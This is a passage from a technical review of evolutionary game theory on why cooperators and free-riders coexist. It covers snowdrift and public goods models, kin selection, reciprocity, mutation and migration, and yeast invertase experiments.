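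The outcome again depends on the boundary between patches, where about half of the cells within range of any given cell are producers. If the benefit rises steeply at the resulting concentration, production is advantageous. If the benefit has levelled off or has not yet begun to rise, production is disadvantageous and non-producers advance. Archetti notes that this reasoning fails once there are many patches, although the two types still coexist in the simulations.

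These results largely reconcile the models, since Borenstein and colleagues never simulated an S-shaped benefit. Under random mixing, diminishing returns are enough for a mixture if the cost falls in the right range, while among cells fixed in place, a mixture also depends on where the benefit curve is steep.

### Chance loss in finite populations

In any finite population without mutation or immigration, one type eventually disappears by chance. How long that takes depends on how strongly selection pulls the population back towards the mixture.

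Suppose that at each step one random individual compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's type with probability

½ + (s/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/(largest possible difference),

where s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, the largest possible difference is 4 and the average advantage of cooperators is 2 − 3x. The odds that the next change adds a cooperator rather than removing one are then

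[1 + s(2 − 3x)/4]/[1 − s(2 − 3x)/4].

The odds are even at the equilibrium, x = 2/3. To lose all its non-cooperators, a population of N individuals has to move N/3 steps upwards against worsening odds. Multiplying the odds against each step gives a factor of about e^(sN/12), and this factor dominates the growth of the expected waiting time:

| Population size | Factor with strong selection (s = 1) | Factor with weak selection (s = 0.1) |
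|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4,200 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 17 million | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁶ | 4,200 |

If the two types were equally fit whatever their shares, the waiting time would grow only in proportion to N. The factor for losing all the cooperators is about e^(sN/3), which is far larger, so chance is likely to remove the non-cooperators first. This is because the mixture is closer to full cooperation and the pull back to it is weaker on that side.

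In a flask of a million cells, chance is very unlikely to eliminate either type unless selection is extremely weak or the experimenter transfers only a few cells at a time. Such losses could be common in an isolated group of a few dozen animals, so finding only one type there is poor evidence against a mixed equilibrium.

In *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, Károlyi and Scheuring used this copying rule to simulate threshold games, with s at 0.6. In populations of 2,000, the mixtures were almost the same as those predicted for infinite populations. Chance can also help cooperators. In *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) started some populations with too few cooperators to spread. In a few runs, random fluctuations carried them over the threshold and into long-term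 coexistence.

### Contributions that vary in size

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, worked out when a population whose members can invest any amount stays at one intermediate investment and when it splits into high and low investors. Their model is the continuous snowdrift game. Let investment range from 0 to 1, and let the benefit from a pair's total investment and the cost of one's own be

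B(x + y) = b₂(x + y)² + b₁(x + y) and C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x.

A rare mutant investing y among residents investing x earns B(x + y) − C(y), while residents earn B(2x) − C(x). Investing slightly more pays as long as the marginal benefit, B′(2x), exceeds the marginal cost, C′(x). The two are equal at

x̂ = (b₁ − c₁)/(2c₂ − 4b₂).

The population evolves towards x̂ from both sides if 2b₂ < c₂. Once it is there, a mutant's payoff differs from the residents' by (b₂ − c₂)(y − x̂)². If c₂ is greater than b₂, mutants on both sides do worse and the population stays uniform. If c₂ is less than b₂, mutants on both sides do better. The population therefore reaches x̂ and then splits, which theorists call evolutionary branching, when

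2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0.

The benefit and cost curves must both flatten as investment rises, and the cost curve must flatten faster than the benefit curve, but less than twice as fast. The factor of two arises because a change by the whole population alters a pair's total investment twice as much as a change by one mutant. A flattening cost curve favours investing either a lot or nothing, because further investment adds little cost for an individual that already invests a lot, while an individual that invests nothing avoids the first units, which add the most cost.

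Two sets of values from Doebeli and Hauert's review show how close the two outcomes can be:

| | Population splits | Population stays uniform |
|---|---|---|
| b₂, b₁ | −1.4, 6 | −1.5, 7 |
| c₂, c₁ | −1.6, 4.56 | −1, 4.6 |
| Investment at x̂ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Relative payoff of a mutant at 0.5 or 0.7 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
| Average payoff if everyone invests 0.60 | 3.02 | 3.84 |
| Share investing fully, if the only types are 0 and 1 | 59% | 63% |
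| Average payoff in that two-type mixture | 2.69 | 3.48 |

In the left-hand case, selection drives the two branches apart until one invests fully and the other invests nothing. This lowers the average payoff by about a tenth but barely changes average investment.

In the right-hand case, a population of full investors and non-investors would merge as Sasaki and Okada described. The mixture is stable as long as no other types exist, but with small mutations the full investors evolve to invest less and the non-investors to invest more. One type may die out on the way, and the survivors then continue to x̂. This merging follows whenever c₂ is greater than b₂ and x̂ lies between 0 and 1. Since b₂ is negative in a snowdrift game, that includes every case in which costs accelerate. Sasaki and Okada found that merging occurred over a wider range of values than splitting.

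Their result undermines the two-type mixture as a long-term prediction, but only where small changes in investment are possible. A microbe that has lost the gene for an enzyme cannot regain production a little at a time. It is more plausible that the two types would merge for behaviour such as time spent on guard, which can change gradually.

With more complicated curves, the two branches do not always end at the extremes. In one example from *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (Hauert, 2004), the higher branch levels off at an intermediate investment. How much members invest at the start can also determine whether a population branches or loses cooperation altogether.

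### Feedback from population density

Changes in density can create a mixture where the game alone would not. In the linear public goods game, a player loses by contributing if the multiplier r is smaller than the group size N. In another model from 2006, which Károlyi and Scheuring summarise, Hauert and colleagues let population density depend on payoffs. As free-riders spread, payoffs fall, density drops and groups shrink. Once N is below r, players gain by contributing, and contributors recover. Density then rises, groups grow and free-riders regain the advantage. The population may settle at a mixture or cycle around it, but it may also die out if contributors become too rare before the groups shrink.

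Károlyi and Scheuring's model sets density externally, through the death rate, to isolate its effect. Individuals interact with whoever occupies a random set of sites, and an empty site contributes nothing, just like a defector. Selection therefore keeps the proportion of all sites that hold cooperators the same as the population thins out, so cooperators make up more of the survivors.

In groups of eight sites where four cooperators are needed and the cost is 0.2 of the benefit, cooperators occupy about 59 percent of sites at the stable mixture. They must occupy more than about 27 percent for cooperation to get started. In a full habitat, 59 percent of individuals cooperate. If deaths leave only 59 percent of sites occupied, everyone cooperates. If fewer than 27 percent are occupied, even a population made up entirely of cooperators is below the threshold, and cooperation collapses abruptly.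 A rising share of cooperators could therefore be a sign of coming collapse rather than health. When one cooperator is enough, there is no threshold, so this collapse does not occur.

Kimmel and colleagues found similar jumps when they changed the size of the neighbourhood that shares an S-shaped benefit. Larger neighbourhoods favoured free-riders, and beyond a critical size the mixture vanished. Random variation in neighbourhood size made coexistence more likely. But in Károlyi and Scheuring's threshold games, small fluctuations raised the share of cooperators while large ones lowered it.

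Free-riders can even protect production when producers can evolve. In *Cheating Promotes Coexistence in a Two-Species One-Substrate Culture Model* (2022), producers make an enzyme that releases food, and they have first access to the food before it diffuses away. In a culture of producers alone, mutants that make slightly less enzyme always spread, until there is too little food and the population dies out. Adding free-riders, which make no enzyme, reduces the advantage of making less, and both types can then persist. But if food diffuses away too quickly, the producers die out and the system collapses.

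### Goods that last

A secreted enzyme may remain active after the cell that made it has died. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods*, therefore tracked the amount of a good, e, separately from the share of cooperators, p. If cooperators produce the good at rate g and it decays at rate u, then

de/dt = gp − ue.

Scale the payoffs so that two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. Let S be the payoff to a cooperator facing a defector, and T the payoff to a defector facing a cooperator. The advantage of cooperating is then S − (S + T − 1)e, which shrinks as the good accumulates. At the mixture,

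e* = S/(S + T − 1) and p* = (u/g)e*.

For the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, S is 2/3 and T is 4/3, so e* is 2/3. If the production and decay rates are equal, the share of cooperators is also 2/3, as before. If the decay rate is 20 percent higher than the production rate, 80 percent of the population must cooperate to maintain the same amount of the good. If it is at least 50 percent higher, even a population made up only of cooperators cannot accumulate enough of the good for defectors to invade, and the mixture disappears.

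Durability also changes how the population reaches the mixture. With equal production and decay rates, it oscillates on the way if

u < 4S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1),

which is about 0.89 in this example. A stock of long-lasting goods keeps supporting defectors after cooperators have become rare, and it takes time to rebuild once cooperators return. The oscillations eventually die away in this model, unlike those in the 2025 model of changing environments described earlier.

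Early swings away from the equilibrium can mislead an experimenter. Brown and Taddei simulated a case with an equilibrium of 50 percent cooperators, where the public good decayed at a rate of 0.01 and none of it was present at the start. For the first 250 time units, or two and a half times the good's average lifetime, one type or the other made up nearly the whole population. An experiment that ended then would seem to show that one type had won. In a small population, that type might actually have won, because the rarer type could have died out by chance.

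### Individuals that respond to others

In a mixture of fixed cooperators and fixed defectors, two defectors sometimes meet and gain nothing. An individual that cooperated only when its partner did not would avoid this outcome. With b = 4 and c = 2, such a responder earns 4 from a fixed cooperator and 2 from a fixed defector. In the usual mixture of two-thirds cooperators, it averages 3.33 while both fixed types average 2.67, so responders spread.

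Responders do not displace defectors, because a defector earns 4 against a responder, who gives way, while two responders average 3, whether both end up cooperating or only one does. The population therefore settles at two-thirds responders and one-third defectors, with an average payoff of 2.67. Fixed cooperators earn only 2 in this mixture and disappear. Doebeli and Hauert describe the equivalent result for animal contests, where a strategy called Bully, which attacks first but retreats from an opponent that fights back, coexists with Hawk.

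A rule based on an outside cue can replace the mixture completely. Under Bourgeois, another strategy from the study of contests, an individual defects when it holds the territory and cooperates when it does not. One partner therefore always cooperates while the other defects, and if each is equally likely to be the holder, each averages a payoff of 3. In a population of Bourgeois players, a fixed cooperator averages 2.5 and a fixed defector 2, so neither can invade. Half the population cooperates at any moment, although every individual follows the same rule. This is condition-dependent behaviour, with possession as the cue instead of the meerkats' hunger.

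Other rules remove partial cooperation. Retaliator, the stable strategy in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, defects only against an opponent that defects, so a population of Retaliators always cooperates. Doebeli and Hauert report that this strategy and the mixture of fixed types are both evolutionarily stable. Which of the two a population reaches depends on its initial mix of strategies. The simple snowdrift prediction is therefore most reliable for organisms that cannot adjust their behaviour to their partners or circumstances.

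### Which predictions are robust

The theory's most dependable prediction is that cooperators and defectors both persist in a large, well-mixed population if a lone cooperator gains by cooperating and the last individual to start cooperating loses by it. A finite population or a long-lasting public good seldom overturns this prediction. A well-shaken culture of two fixed strains is therefore the fairest test of the theory, provided the experiment runs for longer than the good lasts.

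The exact share of cooperators is much less dependable. It varies with density, how quickly the good decays and the distance over which individuals interact, so predicting it requires measuring these as well as cost and benefit. On a surface, one type may even disappear, but that does not show that the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

The least dependable prediction is that a population will contain two distinct types. When contributions can change gradually or individuals can respond to each other, selection may preserve partial cooperation but remove the fixed cooperators and defectors that the basic model assumes.

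## Rival explanations and the observations that separate them

If a tenth of the individuals in a population do not cooperate, payoffs may have brought the population to a mixed equilibrium. The same proportion could also arise because relatives help each other, because mutation keeps producing non-cooperators, or because cooperation is slowly disappearing. Researchers usually have to disturb the population or follow it for many generations to tell these explanations apart.

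### Kin selection and other assortment

An individual's genes can spread through its relatives as well as through its own offspring, and biologists call the resulting selection kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, which Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, traces to 1964, selection favours a cooperative act if

rb > c,

where c is the fitness cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Family ties are not essential. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), van Veelen defines r as the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, minus the chance that a non-cooperator's partner is one. Under random mixing r is zero, and anything that brings cooperators together raises it.

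In a linear public goods game, the rule implies that everyone eventually contributes if relatedness is above a threshold and nobody does if it is below. In the earlier example of five members and a multiplier of 3, a member who contributes 1 loses 0.4 overall, while the other four gain 2.4 between them. Under the version of the rule in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, contributing spreads if 2.4r exceeds 0.4, so the threshold for relatedness, r, is one sixth.

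Kin selection can still produce partial cooperation if help has diminishing returns. Everyone may settle on a moderate amount of help, at which the last unit lowers the helper's fitness by r times as much as it raises the recipient's, where r is their relatedness. This condition is set out in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* If each unit of help lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4(1 − z), where z is the average level of help, full siblings (r = ½) evolve to z = ½. They all behave alike, but a researcher who counted acts of help and not the individuals who helped might wrongly infer a mixture of types.

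A mixture of types is possible too. In the two-player game in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, a cooperator gives up C and brings its partner B, and two cooperators each receive an extra D, which is negative if returns diminish. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a non-cooperator meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

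fC − fD = rB − C + D[r + (1 − r)x].

When D is zero, x drops out and Hamilton's rule remains. When D is negative, the advantage shrinks as cooperators become common, so a mixture can be stable. The snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2 corresponds to B = 4, C = −2 and D = −3, where C is negative because a lone cooperator gains. One of the prisoner's dilemmas that van Veelen analyses corresponds to B = 2.9, C = 0.1 and D = −1.8. Assortment has opposite effects on the mixture in these two games:

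| Relatedness r | Cooperators in the snowdrift game | Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 78% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

At a relatedness of one half, the prisoner's dilemma produces an even mixture of cooperators and defectors in which each type can invade the other. In the field, this would look just like a snowdrift game. A researcher could tell the two apart only by making partners meet at random, because cooperators would then die out in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game.

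A high average relatedness (r) also does not rule out important exploitation. In an example from *Clonality and non-linearity drive facultative-cooperation allele diversity*, 12 of 15 individuals of one genotype live in groups of identical cells and the other three live in mixed groups. Average relatedness is 0.86 across all 15 but 0.28 among those three, and other genotypes can exploit cooperators only in the mixed groups.

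Checking whether rb equals c at the observed mixture doesn't help either if b and c come from fitting a straight line to fitness data. As van Veelen explains, Hamilton's rule then holds whatever the true payoffs are. It will hold both at the equilibrium of a snowdrift game and in a population where relatives help each other. The rule can fail if b and c instead measure how fitness would have differed had the individual acted otherwise, and it does fail at mixtures in the prisoner's dilemma above. A researcher who wants to test the rule therefore has to allow for curved benefits.

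### Reciprocity and punishment

Individuals who meet repeatedly can withhold help from those who have not helped. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, modelled this with a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates with strangers and known cooperators but defects against known defectors. In the model, w is the probability of knowing what a partner will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2, a population playing tit-for-tat resists defectors if w is above one half, but a population of defectors also resists tit-for-tat. With w at 0.8, tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above 25 percent of the population and disappears if it starts below, so there is no stable mixture.

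In the snowdrift game, tit-for-tat and defection can coexist. With the same b and c, the share playing tit-for-tat rises from 67 percent when nobody knows their partner to 75 percent when w is 0.1 and 100 percent when w reaches 0.25, so a little familiarity has a large effect. Peña and colleagues found that repeated group games can also have stable mixtures. A stable mixture therefore doesn't rule out reciprocity, and a researcher who wants to exclude it has to stop individuals from meeting again or recognising each other.

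Punishment makes free-riding less profitable. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, recounts that a cooperative strain that suppressed cheats evolved in laboratory populations of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* that cheats had continuously exploited. Punishment can leave cooperation incomplete if some individuals lose more by contributing than others. If a free-rider has a probability d of being caught and then loses F, individuals who would lose less than dF by contributing do better to contribute, and the others do better to risk being caught. Removing the punishers should then reduce cooperation even if nothing else about the public good changes.

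### Mutation, migration and different resources

Selection may favour cooperators outright while mutation keeps producing non-cooperators. Let q be the share of non-cooperators, u the rate at which cooperators' offspring mutate into them, and s their proportional disadvantage. In each generation, mutation adds u(1 − q) and selection removes about sq(1 − q). The two balance at

q = u/s.

With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶ and a disadvantage of 1 percent, q is 10⁻⁴, or about one non-cooperator in 10,000. To explain a population with 10 percent non-cooperators, mutation would have to be a thousand times as frequent, or the disadvantage a thousand times smaller. Even if mutations in any of 100 genes could each stop cooperation at that rate, the share would be only 1 percent.

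The calculation is less decisive for learned behaviour, because people and some animals try things at random far more often than genes mutate. If one individual in 100 switches to free-riding at random each round of learning, and free-riders do 10 percent worse, the same formula gives a free-rider share of 10 percent. In the simulations in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013), this kind of random exploration allowed altruists, free-riders and parasites to coexist without reciprocity, punishment or rewards.

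Migration can also maintain a much larger share of non-cooperators than genetic mutation can. Suppose cooperators do better in one habitat and non-cooperators in another. If newly arrived non-cooperators make up a fraction m of the cooperators' habitat each generation, the non-cooperators' share settles at m/s, where s is their disadvantage there. With the same 1 percent disadvantage, one immigrant per 1,000 individuals each generation is enough to keep non-cooperators at 10 percent. If a researcher closes the habitat to immigrants, non-cooperators should decline to the level that mutation supports.

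A difference in resources is harder to rule out. The non-cooperators may use a food that the cooperators don't. Each type then has more food available when it is rare, so both can invade and the population returns to a stable mixture, even if the public good plays no part. Not every difference in feeding has this effect. Requejo-Martínez found that a trade-off between using food quickly and using it efficiently could not maintain both types in a well-mixed population, though feedback between resource use and the benefits of parasitism could.

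An experimenter can add the public good from outside to test whether cooperators and defectors coexist because of that good or because they eat different foods. If the good maintains the mixture, cooperators should decline, because they lose fitness by making something everyone already has. If different foods maintain it, both types should persist.

### Changing conditions and changing populations

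The most direct test for condition-dependent behaviour is to change the condition. If an experimenter feeds hungry animals and they begin to help within hours, they are neither a fixed type nor following a simple mixed strategy, because their chance of helping changed with their hunger.

A population may also be partway through losing one type. With an advantage of 1 percent per generation, non-cooperators take about 440 generations to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That is six or seven weeks for bacteria dividing ten times a day, but more than four centuries for an animal that breeds once a year. In a 20-year field study of such an animal, researchers could easily mistake this change for a stable mixture.

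The mix of cheats and cooperators in a microbial culture may stop changing merely because the cells have stopped growing. In the model from *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* (Liu, Wild and West, 2023), an undiluted culture keeps whatever share of cheats it has when its food runs out. An experimenter who started two cultures with different shares of cheats could therefore find that they still differ at the end, even if the rarer type had an advantage throughout. To see whether the shares converge, the experimenter has to dilute the cultures repeatedly and let them regrow.

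Dilution can also produce cycles. Liu and colleagues found that if cheats do better in dense populations, cooperators increase after each dilution and cheats increase as the culture fills up. Both types persist even though the advantage depends on density, not on which type is rarer. When the advantage depended only on the share of cooperators, dilution did not cause cycles. Sampling at several points between dilutions would distinguish the two kinds of advantage.

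### Tests and what passes them

Six observations bear on whether a mixed equilibrium explains partial cooperation:

- Each type increases when it is rare among the other.
- Populations return to the same share from above and below.
- The types have equal payoffs over their whole lives.
- The share shifts as predicted when cost, benefit or group size changes.
- The mixture persists when partners meet at random and only once.
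- In the genome, two alternative versions of a gene for the behaviour have persisted for a long time.

The last test works because two versions of a gene kept apart by selection accumulate differences in the DNA around them. Repeated mutation would instead leave many recent, unrelated losses of the same gene. Biologists have begun to look for both patterns in wild microbes.

The table's predictions are for a population closed to immigrants. The rows for assortment and reciprocity refer to mixtures that would not exist without those mechanisms.

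| Explanation | Each type invades | Returns from both sides | Equal lifetime payoffs | Shifts with cost, benefit and group size | Persists without assortment or repetition | Old alternative alleles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium of fixed types | Yes, unless there is a threshold | Yes, from above any threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the mixture is old |
| Kin selection or other assortment | With curved benefits | With curved benefits | With curved benefits | Yes | No | Possible |
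| Reciprocity or punishment | In some games | In some games | In some games | Yes | No | Possible |
| Mutation–selection balance | No | Yes, usually to a very low share | No | Yes, if the disadvantage changes | Depends on what favours cooperators | No |
| Different habitats with migration | No | No | No | Possible | No | Yes |
| Different resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Condition-dependent behaviour | No fixed types | Yes, often within a lifetime | Not usually | Yes | Yes | No |
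| Population still changing | No | No | No | No stable share | For a time | No |

Specialisation on different resources would produce nearly all the same observations as a mixed equilibrium, so the experiment of supplying the public good is especially important for separating them. Comparing yields helps test a related explanation, that the two types benefit each other. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, social and cheating types still coexisted in all but one of the low-relatedness lines after 41 transfers to fresh cultures. Mutual benefit would have made the mixed lines the most productive, but they yielded less than the more productive type did alone and more than the other type did alone.

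Shifts in the share of cooperators can also fit more than one explanation. *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* reports that relatedness predicts how many genes for cooperation a species carries. This supports kin selection but does not exclude a snowdrift game, in which assortment also raises cooperation.

Invasion experiments can give misleading results for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, found that *Pseudomonas fluorescens* cheats could fail to invade cooperators when the bacteria were adapting to a new environment. Useful mutations were most likely to arise in the cooperators because they were more numerous. A rare type may therefore fail to invade even when the social payoffs favour it. Letting both types adapt to the laboratory before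 mixing them reduces this problem.

### Frequency dependence and weak null results

Negative frequency dependence alone does not show which game is being played. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* describes it as a common feature of cheating, because cheats meet fewer cooperators as they become more common. It also does not guarantee coexistence. In van Veelen's prisoner's dilemma with random mixing, the cooperators' disadvantage grows from 0.1 when they are very rare to 1.9 when nearly everyone cooperates. This is negative frequency dependence, but cooperators do worse than defectors at every frequency and disappear.

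A mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable only if each type does better than the other when rare. Finding this pattern does not establish whether the cause is a snowdrift game, a game among relatives or a difference in diet.

Failing to find a difference in payoffs is even weaker evidence. Suppose that animals leave two offspring on average, with a standard deviation of two, and that a field worker follows 50 cooperators and 50 non-cooperators throughout their lives. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two averages would be about plus or minus 0.8 offspring, or 40 percent of the overall average. Finding no difference is therefore compatible with a large advantage for either type. Detecting a 10 percent difference with reasonable reliability would take nearly 1,600 animals of each type, yet a disadvantage of that size could reduce a type from half the population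 to 1 percent in about 45 generations.

Small samples can also produce apparent differences where none exist. According to van Veelen, four of twelve published tests of Hamilton's rule found apparent violations. Yet all twelve fitted straight lines, and under that method the rule cannot fail if relatedness is calculated from the same behaviour. The most likely cause is that researchers estimated relatedness from other data, such as genetic markers, and the two estimates can differ widely in a small sample.

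### Group predation in *Myxococcus xanthus*

All these tests assume that researchers know which behaviour is cooperative and roughly how its benefits arise. The philosopher Khan argues that this assumption may fail even for a standard example, the "wolf-pack" predation of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. Its cells move in swarms and secrete enzymes that kill and digest other bacteria. Any nearby cell can absorb the released nutrients, so biologists often describe this predation as a linear public goods game. They then have to explain what stops cells that don't produce the enzymes from taking over.

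Khan finds the usual explanations of cooperation incomplete. Limited movement should keep relatives together, but in one study eight of ten fruiting bodies (the spore-bearing structures that starving cells build) were internally diverse. The cells recognise kin only by touch, which does not control which cells absorb nutrients from their surroundings. They may be responding to chemicals from their prey instead of signalling to each other. There is also little evidence that they punish free-riders during predation.

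Khan suggests that the search may have started from the wrong game. If digestion requires a minimum amount of enzyme, a cell gains by making enzyme when its contribution is needed to reach that minimum, even if the cells are unrelated. Alternatively, selection may act on genes that affect several behaviours. Mutations that disrupt the early stages of fruiting-body formation also weaken predation, so a mutant that gains by free-riding during a hunt may do worse when food runs out and the cells form fruiting bodies.

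Whether a strain is a "cooperator" or a "cheat" can also depend on context. Khan reports that cell density strongly affects growth on some prey but hardly affects it on others, and that disrupting the same gene produces a cheat in one genetic background but not in another. Cheating may also be temporary. In one experiment, a strain that needed a cooperative partner to form viable spores evolved the ability to form them alone and replaced the cooperators.

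The evidence on predation is thin, but it fits a threshold better than a straight line. *The Predation Strategy of Myxococcus xanthus* describes single cells that killed *E. coli* but usually left it undigested, presumably because one cell makes too little enzyme. Killing may be less cooperative, since *A Tad-like apparatus is required for contact-dependent prey killing* describes cells that kill on contact. *Two reasons to kill* treats it as unsettled whether predation is cooperative or just the combined effect of cells acting individually. Khan infers free-riding during predation partly from free-riding in the species' other activities.

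Khan is right that biologists should work out which game the organisms are playing before looking for an extra mechanism to explain cooperation. But Khan's further claim that any nonlinear public goods game can maintain cooperation without assortment or enforcement needs qualifying. In the threshold models described earlier, rare contributors cannot spread, and a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors exists only if contributors give up little enough. Biologists could test whether such a mixture occurs in predation by growing producers and non-producers together on prey, at several densities and starting proportions.

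### Relatedness and curved benefits together

Nonlinear games are compatible with kin selection. Khan accepts that kin selection theory does not require benefits to be linear, and argues only that cooperation in a nonlinear game may not need kin selection. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show one way to combine the two, by dividing the extra benefit of joint cooperation equally between actor and recipient in Hamilton's rule. Their result assumes weak selection and concerns which type is more common in the long run, so it does not predict a stable mixture. In their simulations, keeping relatives together could hinder cooperation because relatives then competed with each other.

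A model by Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019), in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, shows both influences at work. *Bacillus thuringiensis* infects insects by making a toxin that perforates the gut. The chance of infection follows an S-shaped curve as the total amount of toxin rises. If a cell makes an amount y and the average in its group of n cells is z, its fitness is

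(1 − ay)/(1 + e^(k−nz)),

where a is the cost per unit of toxin and k is the total amount that gives an even chance of infection. With n = 5, k = 2 and a = 2/3, the stable amount per cell is about 0.17 among unrelated cells, 0.53 at a relatedness of one half and 0.64 among identical cells. The chance of infection rises from about 25 to 66 and then 77 percent. The shape of the benefit is enough to sustain some production without relatedness, and relatedness then triples it or more.

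Patel and colleagues also compared fixed producers with cells that make no toxin. Non-producers did better when they were rare and when each insect swallowed more cells. Grouping similar cells together usually reduced their advantage, but in groups of ten, moderate grouping could increase it. Some groups then had more than enough producers to infect the insect, so their non-producers benefited without making toxin. In other groups, producers made toxin but were too few to infect their insect. When the groups were completely separate, the non-producers' advantage no longer depended on how common either type was.

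## Laboratory competition in yeast that share sugar

Several laboratories have tested for a mixed equilibrium by growing two fixed strains of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, together on sucrose (table sugar). Only one strain makes an enzyme that digests the sucrose, but both live on the resulting sugars.

### How the sugar becomes public

Sucrose is glucose joined to fructose, and yeast uses these two simple sugars more efficiently than sucrose. Producers have a working copy of the gene *SUC2*, which codes for the enzyme invertase. They export invertase through the cell membrane. Outside the membrane, it splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, which transporter proteins then carry into the cell. According to *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* (Koschwanez, Foster and Murray, 2013), over 95 percent of the invertase stays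 in the cell wall. The public good is therefore the glucose and fructose, not the enzyme.

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, estimated that about 99 percent of the sugar diffuses away before the cell that released it can take it in, leaving the producer about 1 percent. Sugar diffuses about 20 times more slowly through the cell wall than through water, but the wall is too thin to hold it back for long. In dilute sucrose, a lone laboratory cell captures too little sugar to grow, while a dense culture releases enough for all its cells.

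Producers also adjust how much invertase they make. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, explain that cells make a little invertase when neither simple sugar is present and about eight times as much when there is a trace of either, but that high glucose switches the gene off. As Gore and colleagues noted, a producer so regulated cooperates when its competitors are non-producers and stops when they are producers, which is the best reply in a snowdrift game. The yeast experiments are therefore closer to the earlier contest between responders and defectors than to one between fixed cooperators and defectors.

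### Invasion from both sides

Gore and colleagues grew producers together with a non-producing mutant that lacked *SUC2*, in well-mixed liquid containing sucrose. Each day they diluted the culture to the same starting density and let it regrow. The producers' share of the culture rose when they were rare and fell when they were common. When producers had no added growth disadvantage, their share settled at about 30 percent.

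This is reciprocal invasion, and it happened in a culture where neighbours were not relatives. Allen and Nowak point out in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) that reciprocal invasion fits nonlinear public goods games as well as the snowdrift game. The difference matters little here, since both kinds of game allow a stable mixture when producers keep some of the benefit.

The experimenters could also change the payoffs. The producers could not make histidine, an amino acid that all cells need, but the non-producers could. Reducing the histidine in the medium slowed the producers' growth and lowered their share, and at the lowest level they disappeared. Adding glucose also lowered their share. The same two strains could therefore play a snowdrift game in one medium and a prisoner's dilemma in another. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of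 metabolic interdependencies* describes a third possible outcome, in which producers take over because making invertase slows their growth only a little or because they capture enough of the sugar.

The glucose result is stronger evidence for a public good than the histidine result, because adding glucose amounts to supplying the public good from outside. Producers declined when glucose was added, which counts against the rival explanation that the two strains were living on different foods.

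Limiting histidine, by contrast, slows a producer's growth whether or not it makes invertase, so the slower growth is not strictly a result of cooperating. Limiting histidine may even help create a mixture, because only producers depend on histidine from the medium, and when it is scarce, each producer can get more of it if producers are rare. Growing the two strains together on glucose with equally little histidine would show how large this effect is. This objection applies less to the 30 percent mixture, because histidine was plentiful in those cultures.

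### Why coexistence is easier to predict than its level

Gore and colleagues explained the mixture with a model that has two main ingredients, the private share and a growth rate that levels off as glucose increases. Let f be the share of producers, ε the fraction of the sugar that a producer keeps, and c the cost of making invertase. Growth rates are then

producers: [ε + f(1 − ε)]^α − c,

non-producers: [f(1 − ε)]^α.

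A rate of 1 is the growth of a culture made up entirely of producers, before subtracting the cost. The exponent α describes how quickly the benefit levels off. Growth measurements at low glucose gave α = 0.15, so ten times as much glucose raises growth by only 41 percent.

A producer surrounded by non-producers has only its private share of glucose. With ε = 0.01, it grows at 0.01^0.15, or about half the full rate, before subtracting c. Its neighbours have almost no glucose, so producers can invade if c is below about 0.50. When almost everyone is a producer, the private share adds only 1 − 0.99^0.15, or about 0.0015, to a producer's growth, so non-producers can invade if c is above about 0.0015. Between these limits, both types persist. If growth rose in proportion to glucose (α = 1), the private share would add 0.01 in any mixture, and one type would always take over.

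The upper limit on c is more than 300 times the lower one, so coexistence does not depend on knowing the cost precisely. The share of producers does:

| Cost c | Producers at equilibrium | Growth compared with producers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.004 | 31% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 72% |
| 0.04 | 1.7% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 47% |

The model matches the observed 30 percent producers only if the cost of making invertase is about 0.004, or 0.4 percent. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured a cost ten times as large. They grew both strains on scarce glucose without sucrose, so producers made invertase but gained nothing from it, and non-producers grew 4 percent faster. The standard error was 1.4 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 1 to 7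 percent. As the cost rises across that range, the predicted share of producers falls from 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

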